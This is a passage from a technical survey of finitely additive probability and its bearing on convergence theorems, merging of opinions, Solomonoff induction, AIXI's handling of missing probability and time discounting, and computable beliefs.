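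Nielsen proved that the approximation property is equivalent to convergence in probability. If the agent's belief in $A$ converges in probability, the event that the agent gives $A$ a probability of at least 1/2 at step $n$ approximates $A$ well for large $n$. This event depends only on the first $n$ observations, and it differs from $A$ only when the agent's error is at least 1/2.

The earlier agent that mixes the delayed signal equally with a fair coin has the approximation property but violates the hitting-time condition. The delayed signal gives probability 1 to the hypothesis that exactly one 1 will ever appear, and the fair coin gives it probability 0, so the agent starts at 1/2. As with the delayed signal in the section on updating, the probability rises towards 1 while only 0s appear and drops to 0 permanently when a 1 appears.

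For any late step fixed in advance, this agent is almost certain that its belief at that step will be nearly correct. Yet it gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis being true and its ending up certain that the hypothesis is false. Its beliefs therefore converge in probability but not almost surely. The agent's belief that the hypothesis is false first exceeds 0.9 when the first 1 comes. The agent is certain that a 1 will come, but its probabilities for the first 1 coming at each particular step add up to only 1/2, so the hitting-time condition fails.

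Nielsen's main theorem was that an agent's beliefs converge to the truth almost uniformly if and only if the agent satisfies both conditions. In September 2026, Khan and colleagues showed that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

### The order of the quantifiers

The error is in the combination stage. Given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, Nielsen approximates $A$ so closely that $S$ has a probability below $\varepsilon\delta/2$. By the hitting-time condition, the probability that the agent's belief in $S$ ever exceeds $\delta$ is then below $\varepsilon/2$. Excluding both $S$ and this crossing event leaves only sequences on which the error stays within $\delta$ from some step on. The exceptional event $E$ has a probability below $\varepsilon$, but it depends on $\delta$. The argument establishes

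$$\forall\varepsilon\;\forall\delta\;\exists E,\qquad\text{whereas almost-uniform convergence requires}\qquad\forall\varepsilon\;\exists E\;\forall\delta.$$

A countably additive agent can pass from one to the other by combining the exceptional events for smaller and smaller $\delta$. If these events have probabilities below $\varepsilon/2,\varepsilon/4,\varepsilon/8,\dots$, their union has probability below $\varepsilon$. For a finitely additive agent, the union may have probability 1, as in a fair lottery with countably many tickets, where each ticket has probability 0 of winning but some ticket is certain to win.

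### A counterexample in two parts

Khan and colleagues constructed an agent for which this gap cannot be closed. The agent gives some weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to a delayed signal followed only by 0s. The rest of its belief is countably additive, and in that part the first 1 comes at step $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. That 1 is followed by fair coin tosses with probability $\eta_k$, and by all 0s otherwise.

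The critical hypothesis is that a second 1 will come. Since the delayed-signal part gives probability 0 to a first 1 at any particular step, the agent's probability for the hypothesis when the first 1 comes at step $k$ is exactly $\eta_k$. If only 0s follow, this is also its error at that moment. Khan and colleagues choose the values as follows:

| Step of the first 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 8, 24, 40, 56, … | and so on |
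|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $\eta_k$ of a second 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | … |

Each column has infinitely many steps. The delayed-signal part uses a free ultrafilter in which a set of steps is large whenever it contains all but finitely many steps from all but finitely many columns. Dropping the first 98 columns leaves a large set, so the delayed-signal part assigns probability 1 to $\eta_k$ being at most 1/100 when the signal comes. The same is true for every other positive threshold, so the hitting-time condition holds.

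To keep the error about a second 1 within $1/m$ from some common time onward, one has to exclude sequences whose only 1 comes late and in a column with $\eta_k$ above $1/m$. Sequences with an early 1 can stay, because the 0s that follow soon bring the error down. Only finitely many columns have $\eta_k$ above $1/m$, so the delayed-signal part gives the excluded event probability 0. The countably additive part gives it a probability that can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a later cutoff for "late".

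But combining these exclusions for all $m$ removes all but finitely many steps from every column. The removed steps form a large set, so the combined event has probability at least $\alpha$, however small the probabilities of the separate events were.

No other exceptional event works either. Removing any event with probability below $\alpha$ leaves a large set of steps, and every large set contains infinitely many steps from some column. If that column has value 1/5, for example, errors of 1/5 keep occurring at later and later steps, so there is no common timetable.

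The agent's beliefs still converge almost surely. It gives positive probability to each sequence with exactly one 1, so on any such sequence it gradually becomes convinced, as it sees more 0s after the signal, that no second 1 is coming. The agent that mixes the delayed signal only with a fair coin gives each of these sequences probability 0, so it can never correct its mistake.

If $\eta_k=1/(k+1)$ instead, the agent is still merely finitely additive, but its beliefs converge almost uniformly for every Borel event. An agent can therefore violate countable additivity and still have the strongest of the three convergence guarantees.

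### What remains of Nielsen's other results

A separate mistake affects Nielsen's proofs that certain kinds of agent exist. An event is *open* if, whenever it is true, some finite history verifies it. Nielsen looked for finitely additive agents that agree with a fair coin on every open event but disagree with it on some other Borel event, but no such agents exist. Every Borel event contains a closed event (the complement of an open one) and is contained in an open event, and these two can be chosen so that their fair-coin probabilities are as close as we like. The agent agrees with the fair coin on both, so its probability for the Borel event lies between theirs and must equal the fair coin's.

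Nielsen's proposed construction gives probability 1 to a countable set that contains, for each finite history, a sequence beginning with that history. The sequences that share the first $j+2$ observations of the set's $j$th member, for at least one $j$, form an open event that contains the whole set. The construction must therefore give this event probability 1 as well, but its fair-coin probability is at most $\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac14$.

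The freedom that finite additivity allows an agent with fixed finite predictions therefore begins with open events such as "a 1 comes at some step". Khan and colleagues reproved some of Nielsen's results and left others undecided:

| Claim in Nielsen's article | Status |
|---|---|
| The approximation property is equivalent to convergence in probability | Unaffected |
| The two conditions together are equivalent to almost-uniform convergence | False, though both are necessary |
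| The two conditions together imply almost-sure convergence | Open in general, but true for a family of mixtures that includes the counterexample |
| Uncountably many merely finitely additive agents converge almost uniformly | True, with a new proof |
| Uncountably many agents satisfy the hitting-time condition but lack the approximation property | Open |
| Uncountably many agents have the approximation property but do not converge almost surely | Unaffected |
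| Such agents violate the hitting-time condition | True for Nielsen's own examples, with a new proof |

### Almost-sure convergence without countable additivity

Khan and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which beliefs converge almost surely for every Borel event. The agent gives weight 1/2 to the delayed signal, 1/4 to a fair coin, and 1/4 to sequences with exactly one 1, where the 1 appears at step $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$.

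The set of all sequences with exactly one 1 is countable and has probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, since the fair coin gives it probability 0. But the sequence whose only 1 comes at step $k$ has probability $\tfrac14\cdot2^{-k}$, and these probabilities add up to only $\tfrac14$.

We can see why the agent's beliefs converge by replacing its belief in a delayed signal with certainty that no 1 will ever come. The result is a countably additive companion measure with the same finite predictions. For any event $A$, the agent's probability after any finite history equals the companion's probability for an event that matches $A$ except perhaps on the all-zero sequence.

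Lévy's theorem applies to the companion, so convergence can fail only on an event that the companion gives probability zero. This event cannot contain a sequence with exactly one 1, because the companion gives every such sequence positive probability. The original agent's delayed-signal part therefore also gives the event probability zero. The all-zero sequence, where the two hypotheses may differ, has probability zero for the original agent too.

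Almost-sure convergence for every event therefore does not characterize countable additivity. It also does not prevent the foregone conclusions, and the resulting losses, described in the section on updating. The agent in this example gives probability 1/4 to a second 1 ever appearing. Yet it is certain that a first 1 will appear and that the probability will then rise to 1/2, because the fair coin and the single signal explain the first 1 equally well at whatever step it appears.

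Convergence with probability 1 is also a weaker guarantee under finite additivity. Suppose an agent is certain, for each hypothesis on an infinite list, that its belief in that hypothesis will converge to the truth. If the agent is countably additive, it is also certain that all these beliefs will converge to the truth. An agent that is only finitely additive cannot infer this, because countably many null events can have a union of positive probability. In the simple example the inference happens to be safe, since none of the exceptional events contains a sequence with exactly one 1.

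No one has found a condition that characterizes almost-sure convergence. The hitting-time condition is not necessary, because the agent in the simple example violates it. That agent is certain that its belief in a second 1 will cross a threshold of 0.4, but its probabilities that the belief first crosses at each particular step add up to only 1/2. For almost-uniform convergence, Khan and colleagues suggest strengthening the hitting-time condition to control all thresholds at once, but they leave open what the weakest sufficient version would be.

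### When opinions merge

Convergence theorems also concern agreement between agents. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two countably additive agents, $P$ and $Q$, such that $Q$ gives probability zero to every event to which $P$ does. They proved that, with $Q$-probability 1,

$$\sup_E\,\bigl|P(E\mid\omega^t)-Q(E\mid\omega^t)\bigr|\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

The supremum covers every Borel event $E$, including events about the infinite future. So if $Q$ is the true distribution of the data, $P$'s forecasts become accurate uniformly over all such events.

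Nielsen gives a short proof. Under countable additivity, there is a function $q$ such that $Q(E)$ is the integral of $q$ over $E$ with respect to $P$, for every event $E$. Let $q_t$ be $P$'s expectation of $q$ given the first $t$ observations, which equals the ratio $Q(\omega^t)/P(\omega^t)$. Then for every $E$

$$\bigl|P(E\mid\omega^t)-Q(E\mid\omega^t)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{E_P\bigl(|q_t-q|\,\big|\,\omega^t\bigr)}{q_t}.$$

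A more general form of Lévy's theorem implies that $q_t$ tends to $q$ and that the right side tends to zero. The proof thus uses countable additivity both to obtain $q$ and to show that $q_t$ converges to it.

The convergence step fails for the doubter's beliefs about the law "every observation is 0". Let $P$ be the doubter, who gives the law probability 1/2, and let $Q$ be certain of it. The function $q$ exists and equals 2 on the all-zero sequence and 0 elsewhere. But both agents predict every 0 with certainty, so $q_t$ is always 1 and does not converge to 2. After any number of 0s, $P$ still gives probability 1/2 to an eventual 1, while $Q$ gives it probability 0.

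*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni 2014) determines which finitely additive agents avoid such persistent disagreement. The result uses convergence in probability and requires that $Q(E_n)$ tend to zero for every sequence of events with $P(E_n)$ tending to zero. It would be too weak to require only that $Q$ give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under $P$. Suppose $P$ gives ticket $k$ probability $2^{-k}$ and $Q$ describes a fair lottery over the same infinite set of tickets. The weaker condition holds because every ticket has positive probability under $P$. But the probability that the winning number is above $n$ tends to zero under $P$ and is 1 under $Q$ for every $n$.

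They prove that an agent merges with every compatible agent if and only if its beliefs are not a mixture of two different beliefs that make the same finite predictions. No data can favour one component of such a mixture over the other, so an agent with mixed beliefs never comes to agree with someone who holds just one of the components. The doubter, who mixes certainty of the law with a delayed signal, is such an agent.

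The condition is equivalent to the approximation property, by a theorem that Detlef Plachky published in 1976. A finitely additive agent therefore merges in probability with every compatible agent if and only if it converges to the truth in probability. All countably additive agents satisfy the condition, as do some others, such as the agent that mixes the delayed signal with a fair coin. That agent's two components make different predictions, so evidence can distinguish them.

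### Testing a forecaster who may be bluffing

Pomatto and colleagues connect merging with the problem of exposing a false expert. A tester, Alice, announces which finite histories will lead her to reject each possible answer, then asks Bob for a probability for every event. Her test must be fair, so experts who report their real beliefs must give themselves at least, say, a 99 percent chance of passing. Bob knows nothing about the data but may choose his answer at random. All answers must satisfy Savage's postulates, so they must allow arbitrarily fine divisions of the states.

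If Alice accepts only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, she can expose Bob. For such opinions, the fine divisions can consist of finite-history events, so each opinion assigns a probability below 1 percent to a long enough run of 0s. She can reject an opinion if the data begin with such a run. For a fair coin, seven 0s are enough, because their probability is 1/128. If Bob randomizes among finitely many opinions, some run of 0s is long enough to reject them all.

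If Alice accepts every finitely additive opinion that satisfies Savage's postulates, Bob can pass any fair test with a probability as close to 99 percent as he likes, whatever the data turn out to be. The proof treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses how the data arise and Bob chooses what to report. Even if Nature has settled on a single sequence, Bob can match it by reporting that the data will depart from that sequence at a step chosen by a fair infinite lottery. This opinion allows the possibilities to be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability, yet it gives every finite beginning of the sequence probability 1. Since Bob can answer each choice of Nature, a minimax theorem then shows that he has a single random strategy that works against all of them.

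Merging makes no such difference without bluffing, because Alice can test an honestly reported opinion by choosing an event to which it gives low probability. Even if she accepts only opinions that merge, she cannot require a bluffer to fail on all but a topologically small set of sequences. Some merging opinion gives every topologically small set probability zero, so an honest expert who held it would be certain to fail such a test. Under countable additivity, such tests do exist.

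### Agents built from one-step forecasts

An older approach keeps many of the classical theorems by restricting which finitely additive beliefs an agent may have. In a 1965 book on gambling, Dubins and Savage described an agent by a *strategy*, which gives a probability distribution for the first observation and, after every finite history, a distribution for the next one. These distributions need only be finitely additive. Averaging them step by step gives a probability for every event whose outcome is known by the time some stopping rule stops. A stopping rule may depend on the observations but must eventually stop on every sequence.

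Many limit theorems concern events that no stopping rule can settle. Dubins and Savage conjectured that the strategic probabilities they had defined extend naturally to such events, and *Some Finitely Additive Probability* (Purves and Sudderth, 1976) confirmed this. In the extension, an open event receives the highest probability with which any stopping rule can verify it, and every Borel event lies between a closed and an open event of nearly equal probability. Many classical limit theorems then carry over. *A finitely additive version of Kolmogorov's law of the iterated logarithm* (Chen, 1976) extends a theorem about how far sums of independent random quantities stray from their expected values in the long run. According to *Completeness of L1 Spaces over Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Gangopadhyay and Rao, 1999), a substantial part of classical probability theory now has a strategic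 version.

For an agent that observes only 0s and 1s, this approach fully restores countable additivity. By the compactness argument from the first section, every stopping rule on such sequences must stop by some fixed step. Strategies therefore exclude the delayed signal, because if the agent forecasts 0 with certainty after every history, every stopping rule has zero probability of reaching a 1, and the agent is certain that none will ever come.

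A strategic agent can be merely finitely additive when there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose its first observation is a number $N$ from a fair infinite lottery, and a signal is certain to follow $N$ steps later. Before observing $N$, the agent is certain that the signal will come but gives probability zero to each particular step. Unlike the delayed-signal agent, it will know the exact step after one observation.

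Many finitely additive beliefs do not come from strategies. *Nearly Strategic Measures* (Armstrong and Sudderth 1981) proves that every finitely additive probability for a pair of observations is a unique mixture of two parts. Strategies can approximate one part as closely as one likes. The other is *singular* to every strategy, meaning that for any strategy some event is nearly certain under one and nearly impossible under the other. *Singularity with Respect to Strategic Measures* (Prikry and Sudderth 1980) shows that the whole probability can be singular, even when the beliefs are easy to describe. In its construction, the number that the agent will see second is chosen first, and the other number is then chosen independently of it. For some finitely additive distributions of the two numbers, no system for forecasting the second observation from the first comes close to the agent's beliefs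 about the pair.

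## Error bounds for agents that mix over hypotheses

The convergence theorems in the previous section concern the long run and do not limit how badly an agent may predict in the meantime. Computer scientists who study ideal predictors usually want a guarantee that holds after every finite number of observations. The best-known guarantee of this kind can be proved in one line of algebra. It requires the agent to give each hypothesis a positive prior weight but does not require countable additivity.

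### The mixture bound

Suppose an agent considers countably many hypotheses, and hypothesis $i$ gives each finite history $x$ a probability $\mu_i(x)$. The agent gives hypothesis $i$ a weight $w_i>0$, and the weights add up to at most 1. Its own probability for a history is the *Bayesian mixture*

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

and it predicts the next symbol by conditionalizing on the history so far.

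*Log loss* measures how well it predicts. A forecaster that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that actually came pays $\ln(1/p)$. A forecast of 1/2 costs 0.69, a forecast of 1/100 costs 4.6, and a forecast of zero costs an infinite amount. The successive forecasts multiply to give the probability of the whole history, so their logarithms add, and the agent's total loss on $x$ is $\ln(1/\xi(x))$. Hypothesis $i$ would have lost $\ln(1/\mu_i(x))$. The sum that defines $\xi(x)$ has no negative terms, so $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Therefore, whenever $\mu_i(x)>0$,

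$$\ln\frac1{\xi(x)}-\ln\frac1{\mu_i(x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac1{w_i}.$$

Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff induction* that this holds on every finite sequence. If a hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, the agent's total loss never exceeds the hypothesis's loss by more than 6.91, even if all the hypotheses are false. If the hypothesis correctly predicts every symbol with certainty, its loss is zero. The agent can then assign a probability of 1/2 or less to the actual next symbol no more than nine times, because ten such forecasts would bring its total loss to at least 6.93.

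The proof uses only the fact that a whole is at least as large as any one of its parts, which finite additivity already guarantees. It does not involve infinite sequences or limits of beliefs.

### Waiting for the first 1

Under hypothesis $k$, the first 1 comes at step $k$ and only 0s follow. Each hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty, so if hypothesis $k$ is true, the agent's total loss is exactly $\ln(1/w_k)$.

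| Prior over the step of the first 1 | Total loss if it comes at step $k$ | At $k=10$ | At $k=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-k}$ | $k\ln2$ | 6.9 | 693 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $\ln(k(k+1))$ | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| Fair lottery over the first million steps | $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$ | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Fair infinite lottery | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Half $2^{-k}$, half fair infinite lottery | $(k+1)\ln2$ | 7.6 | 694 |

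With weights $2^{-k}$, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the next symbol being a 1 until the 1 arrives. Its loss is $\ln2$ at each of the first $k$ steps and zero afterwards.

An agent that uses the fair infinite lottery gives each hypothesis weight zero. At every step it is certain that the next symbol is a 0, so it predicts better than all the others until the 1 arrives and then suffers an infinite loss. It also cannot update by the ratio formula. Sterkenburg, borrowing Kelly's phrase, says that a predictor in this position would "go into a coma". Dubins's conditional probabilities, from the section on non-conglomerability, could supply forecasts for the later steps, but the agent has already incurred the loss. For a fair lottery over the first $N$ steps, the bound is $\ln N$, and the guarantee disappears because this bound grows without limit as $N$ does.

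The last row combines the fair lottery with positive weights. This agent violates countable additivity, but its loss is only $\ln2$ higher than in the first row. In general, if an agent moves a share $d$ of its belief to a merely finitely additive part and scales down its other weights to match, the bound for each hypothesis rises by at most $\ln(1/(1-d))$, which is about 4.6 even for $d=0.99$. Adding a merely finitely additive part to positive weights therefore leaves a bound in place, although uniform ignorance over infinitely many hypotheses removes the guarantee.

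Countable additivity alone does not make the weights positive either. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over all biases of a coin gives each bias probability zero. It still predicts well, because biases close to the true one make similar forecasts. Its probability for a given history with $h$ 1s in $n$ tosses is $1/\bigl((n+1)\binom nh\bigr)$. Any fixed bias gives that history probability at most $1/\binom nh$, since it makes all $\binom nh$ histories with $h$ 1s equally probable. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best bias by at most $\ln(n+1)$, or about 13.8 after a million tosses. In the infinite lottery, neighbouring hypotheses don't help, because only hypothesis $k$ predicts that the first 1 comes at step $k$.

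An agent can have a low log loss without identifying the truth. The doubter from the section on laws gives "every observation is 0" a weight of 1/2, so its loss relative to the law never exceeds $\ln2$. While the law holds, its loss is in fact zero, but the doubter never becomes more confident that the law is true.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that covers every hypothesis a computer can express. If fair coin tosses supply the input to a universal computer, one that can run any program, then a given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The *universal prior* of a history is the probability that the computer's output begins with that history. Under this prior, Troiani and Murfet (2026) write in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, "the likely strings are those with many short explanations."

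One can also write the universal prior as a Bayesian mixture, usually giving each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The mixture bound is then $K\ln2$. If a weather model takes a thousand bits to describe, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 693 more than the model's, no matter how long the weather record is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the limit theorem that the universal prior's forecasts merge with those of any computable probability that generates the data.

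The mixture contains only countably many hypotheses, but it can also handle continuous families, such as coins of every possible bias. Troiani and Murfet prove that for every computable Bayesian model, a single program produces the model's average over its parameters, up to a constant factor. The universal prior therefore predicts as well as that average, up to a constant additional loss.

A finite list of programs has 99 percent of the total weight, which is an example of the lopsidedness de Finetti complained about. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the weights with a theorem that limits how far any predictor can outperform Solomonoff's. The limit is the amount of information that the predictor's description shares with the data, so a predictor can do much better only if its designer built part of the answer into it. This is a good reply to someone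 who offers another predictor, but it does not single out one set of weights, because the amount of shared information depends on the choice of universal computer.

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter shows that no other predictor can have significantly smaller error bounds and argues that the weights $2^{-K}$ are optimal. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the success. The guarantee comes from *dominance*, the inequality $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, which holds for any positive weights. Changing the universal computer can change the probability of a particular sequence by any factor. Someone who sides with de Finetti could accept all this and conclude that an agent needs some positive weights to have a guarantee, without agreeing that rationality requires particular ones.

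### Missing probability

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Such a program adds to the probability of the history it has printed but not to the probability of any continuation. The universal prior $M$ is therefore only a *semimeasure*, which satisfies

$$M(x0)+M(x1)\;\le\;M(x),$$

and the left side can be smaller. One cannot simply leave these programs out, because no algorithm can identify them all. In a merely finitely additive probability, infinitely many parts can add up to less than the whole. In a semimeasure, two parts can.

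*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a source that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin tosses. The first symbol is a 0 with probability 1/4 and a 1 with probability 1/4, so the two probabilities sum to 1/2 instead of 1.

The gap does little harm to prediction, because dominance and the bound still hold. Solomonoff proposed closing the gap by dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total at each step. Since the total is at most 1, this never lowers the probability of the symbol that comes next, so it never increases the loss.

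The gap matters more for an agent that acts. Marcus Hutter set out AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step, the agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It predicts with an interactive version of the universal mixture and chooses the actions that maximize its expected total reward.

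AIXI's predictions have an error bound, but *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that no AI system can have a simple bound of this kind on its rewards. For example, one world might pay a dollar a day forever if the agent's first action is to go left, and nothing otherwise, while another does the same for going right. Whatever the agent does first, it forfeits all reward in one of them. A predictor's forecasts do not affect the data, so one can score it and its rivals on the same sequence, but an agent's actions help determine what it sees.

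### Termination or ignorance

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if dying meant entering a state in which every later reward is zero.

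This makes the agent's behaviour depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If all rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that would certainly kill it. Subtracting a constant that makes all rewards negative leads the same agent to seek death, because death's reward of zero is now the best it can get. With ordinary probabilities, this subtraction would not change its choices. AIXI also grows more confident of surviving as it ages, whatever the real danger. Every new observation eliminates the programs that would have stopped by then, so its estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero. It may still believe that actions it never tries would be fatal.

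Wyeth and Hutter doubt that programs which stop printing have much to do with death. They suggest instead that a program that stops printing merely gives no further predictions, so the missing probability represents ignorance. They replace the semimeasure with the set of all probability measures obtained by distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. In the example of the source that may print nothing, the probability that the first symbol is a 0 can then be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent evaluates each plan by its lowest expected utility over this set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral.

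The two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. In another of their examples, a safe action always pays 1. A risky one pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the payment arrives. Step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability is death, always taking the risk is worth

$$\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23,$$

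so the agent should play safe. If the missing probability is ignorance and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst continuation pays 1 at each step. The risky plan is then worth $\sum_t2^{-t}(1+2^{-t})=\frac43$, and the agent should take the risk. When the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation pays nothing, just as death does, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values agree.

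They concede that treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Sterkenburg has a different objection to reading the gap as the end of the world, which is that a possible end could be encoded in the data like any other event. Neither interpretation requires merely finitely additive beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure that gives the empty history probability 1 corresponds to exactly one countably additive probability on finite and infinite sequences together, which assigns the missing probability to the finite ones. This resembles Stinchcombe's device of adding ideal states to account for probability that the ordinary states lack.

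### Weighting infinitely many time steps

An agent that lives forever may collect infinite total reward under many different plans, so AIXI needs a way to compare endless streams of rewards. The choice between countable and finite additivity also arises here, because we can treat the importance of time steps as a probability distribution over them.

Discounting gives each time step $t$ a positive weight, and the weights have a finite total. Dividing them by this total gives a countably additive probability on the time steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first 459 steps have 99 percent of the weight. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) point out in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* that no countably additive weighting can treat all periods equally. Countable additivity rules out a fair infinite lottery for the same reason.

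The main alternative to discounting is the long-run average reward, which weights a set of time steps by its limiting frequency. Each step therefore has weight zero, so the weighting is only finitely additive. Reward streams whose averages do not converge require an extension of the weighting, and the existence proof in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) relies on the axiom of choice.

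An agent that maximizes its long-run average is indifferent to any finite delay. A job that pays a dollar per step forever averages a dollar per step whether it starts now or in a billion steps, because the first billion steps have zero total weight. So the agent would not pay a cent per step forever to start sooner.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives nothing until it first performs a certain action. If it does so at step $k$, it receives a single reward of $1-1/k$. An agent that knows it will live for $m$ steps should wait until the last one, so in the limit as $m$ grows, it never acts and receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should act at step 4. Wyeth and Hutter use the same rewards to show that an undiscounted agent may have no best plan, since acting one step later is always better.

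*Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for an agent that cares partly about the near future and partly about the long run. The agent earns 1 per step until it invests, nothing on the step when it invests, and 1.5 on every later step. It cares equally about discounted reward, with weight $2^{-t}$ on step $t$, and long-run average reward.

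| When the agent invests | Discounted reward | Long-run average | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Step 2 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 1.1875 |
| Step 3 | 0.9375 | 1.5 | 1.21875 |
| Step 10 | 0.9995 | 1.5 | 1.24976 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Postponing the investment always helps, because delay leaves the long-run part of the agent's value unchanged and increases the discounted part. But never investing is the worst plan in the table. The agent is in a similar position to the coin and lottery agent choosing a cutoff. If it commits to investing at step 10, it comes within a thousandth of the best possible value, but if it reconsiders at each step and finds one more delay worthwhile, it never invests.

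If the agent cared only about the long-run average, investing at any finite step would be worth 1.5. It would then have infinitely many best plans, but never a reason to stop waiting. If it broke each tie in favour of delay, its average would be 1.

Flesch and colleagues prove that the agent always has an optimal strategy if the weighting of steps is countably additive and there are finitely many situations and actions. They also construct a weighting that gives each individual step zero weight and leaves the agent with no optimal strategy. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at an odd step and a reward of 1 at the even step after it. Half of the weight is on the odd steps. The other half is on the multiples of 4, all of it is also on the multiples of 8, and so on for every higher power of 2. The agent does better by taking the even reward only at multiples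 of higher and higher powers of 2, but if it takes the even reward so rarely that its frequency is zero, it loses the half of the value that comes from the even steps.

That weighting is peculiar because moving a set of steps by one place can change its weight. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) shows that the problem does not arise for a single agent whose weighting is shift-invariant, again with finitely many situations and actions. Some strategy is optimal for every discount rate close enough to zero, and any such strategy that depends only on the current situation is also optimal for every shift-invariant weighting. In the investment example, that strategy is to invest at once. A designer can therefore break a long-run agent's ties by choosing what an almost perfectly patient discounting agent would do.

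This remedy can fail when the agent has an opponent. In the Big Match, the opponent secretly chooses left or right at each step. While the agent waits, it earns 1 whenever the opponent chooses right. The agent may stop at any step, after which it earns 1 forever if the opponent chose left at that step and 0 forever otherwise. Under ordinary long-run averages, the agent can guarantee itself almost 1/2 per step. Neyman constructs a shift-invariant weighting under which the agent cannot guarantee itself any positive amount, although the opponent still cannot hold it below 1/2.

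If both the agent's beliefs and its weighting of time are merely finitely additive, its long-run expected reward can also depend on whether expectations are taken before or after averaging over time. Suppose an agent with the delayed-signal belief will earn a dollar per step once the signal has come. At every step it is certain that the signal has not come yet, so its expected reward is zero, and so is the long-run average of these expectations. But the agent is also certain that the signal will come eventually, and on every sequence in which it does, the long-run average reward is one dollar. Flesch and colleagues take expectations at each step before averaging over time, which gives zero. Averaging over time first gives one dollar.

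A designer who wants patience without these difficulties can let the agent's horizon grow with age. With a discount factor of 0.95, half of the remaining weight lies within the next 14 steps, however old the agent is. Hutter recommends considering weights such as $1/(k(k+1))$ for step $k$. Half of the weight remaining at step $k$ then lies within the next $k$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. The weighting is still countably additive. Hutter also proves that if the average reward and the discounted value of the future both approach limits as time passes, the two limits are equal.

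Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI allows goals other than reward, and they prove that an optimal policy always exists if the utility is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough history determines it to any accuracy. Discounted reward is continuous, but long-run average reward is not, because no finite history constrains it. If there are finitely many possible observations and actions, the argument about discounting from the section on updating extends to every continuous utility, so the value of a policy depends only on the agent's predictions about finite histories.

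## What a program can believe: computability and arithmetic

A program can have only the beliefs it can calculate. This restriction seems both to require countable additivity and to rule it out. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that any coherent probabilities a program can calculate must be countably additive. But in arithmetic, a form of countable additivity would make an agent certain of every truth about the natural numbers, and no program can calculate those beliefs.

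### Why computable beliefs are continuous

A real number is *computable* if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. For example, π is computable, although no program ever finishes printing its digits. A probability function takes events as inputs, and an event may be an arbitrary infinite set of natural numbers. Lopez-Wild therefore uses a machine that reads an endless description of the event piece by piece and prints better and better approximations to its probability.

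The machine cannot erase what it has printed. Whenever it prints something, it has read only a finite part of the description, so it prints the same thing for every event whose description begins with that part. Every function that such a machine computes is therefore continuous.

As the first section showed, countable additivity is also a form of continuity, since it requires that if events grow towards their union, their probabilities approach the union's. Lopez-Wild combines these two facts to prove that no merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated algebra is computable. An *algebra* is a class of events closed under "and", "or" and "not", and it is countably generated if one can build it from countably many events.

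The fair infinite lottery illustrates the difficulty. In a simplified version of Lopez-Wild's example, the machine receives the answers to "is 1 in the set?", "is 2 in the set?" and so on. If every answer is yes, the set contains all the numbers and has probability 1, so the machine must print an estimate above 3/4 after some number $m$ of answers. But if the first $m$ answers are yes and all the later ones are no, the set is $\{1,\dots,m\}$, which has probability 0, and the machine cannot retract its estimate.

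A machine that gives ticket $n$ probability $2^{-n}$ avoids this problem. After 20 answers, the remaining tickets have a total probability of less than one in a million, so the machine can compute the set's probability to within that amount.

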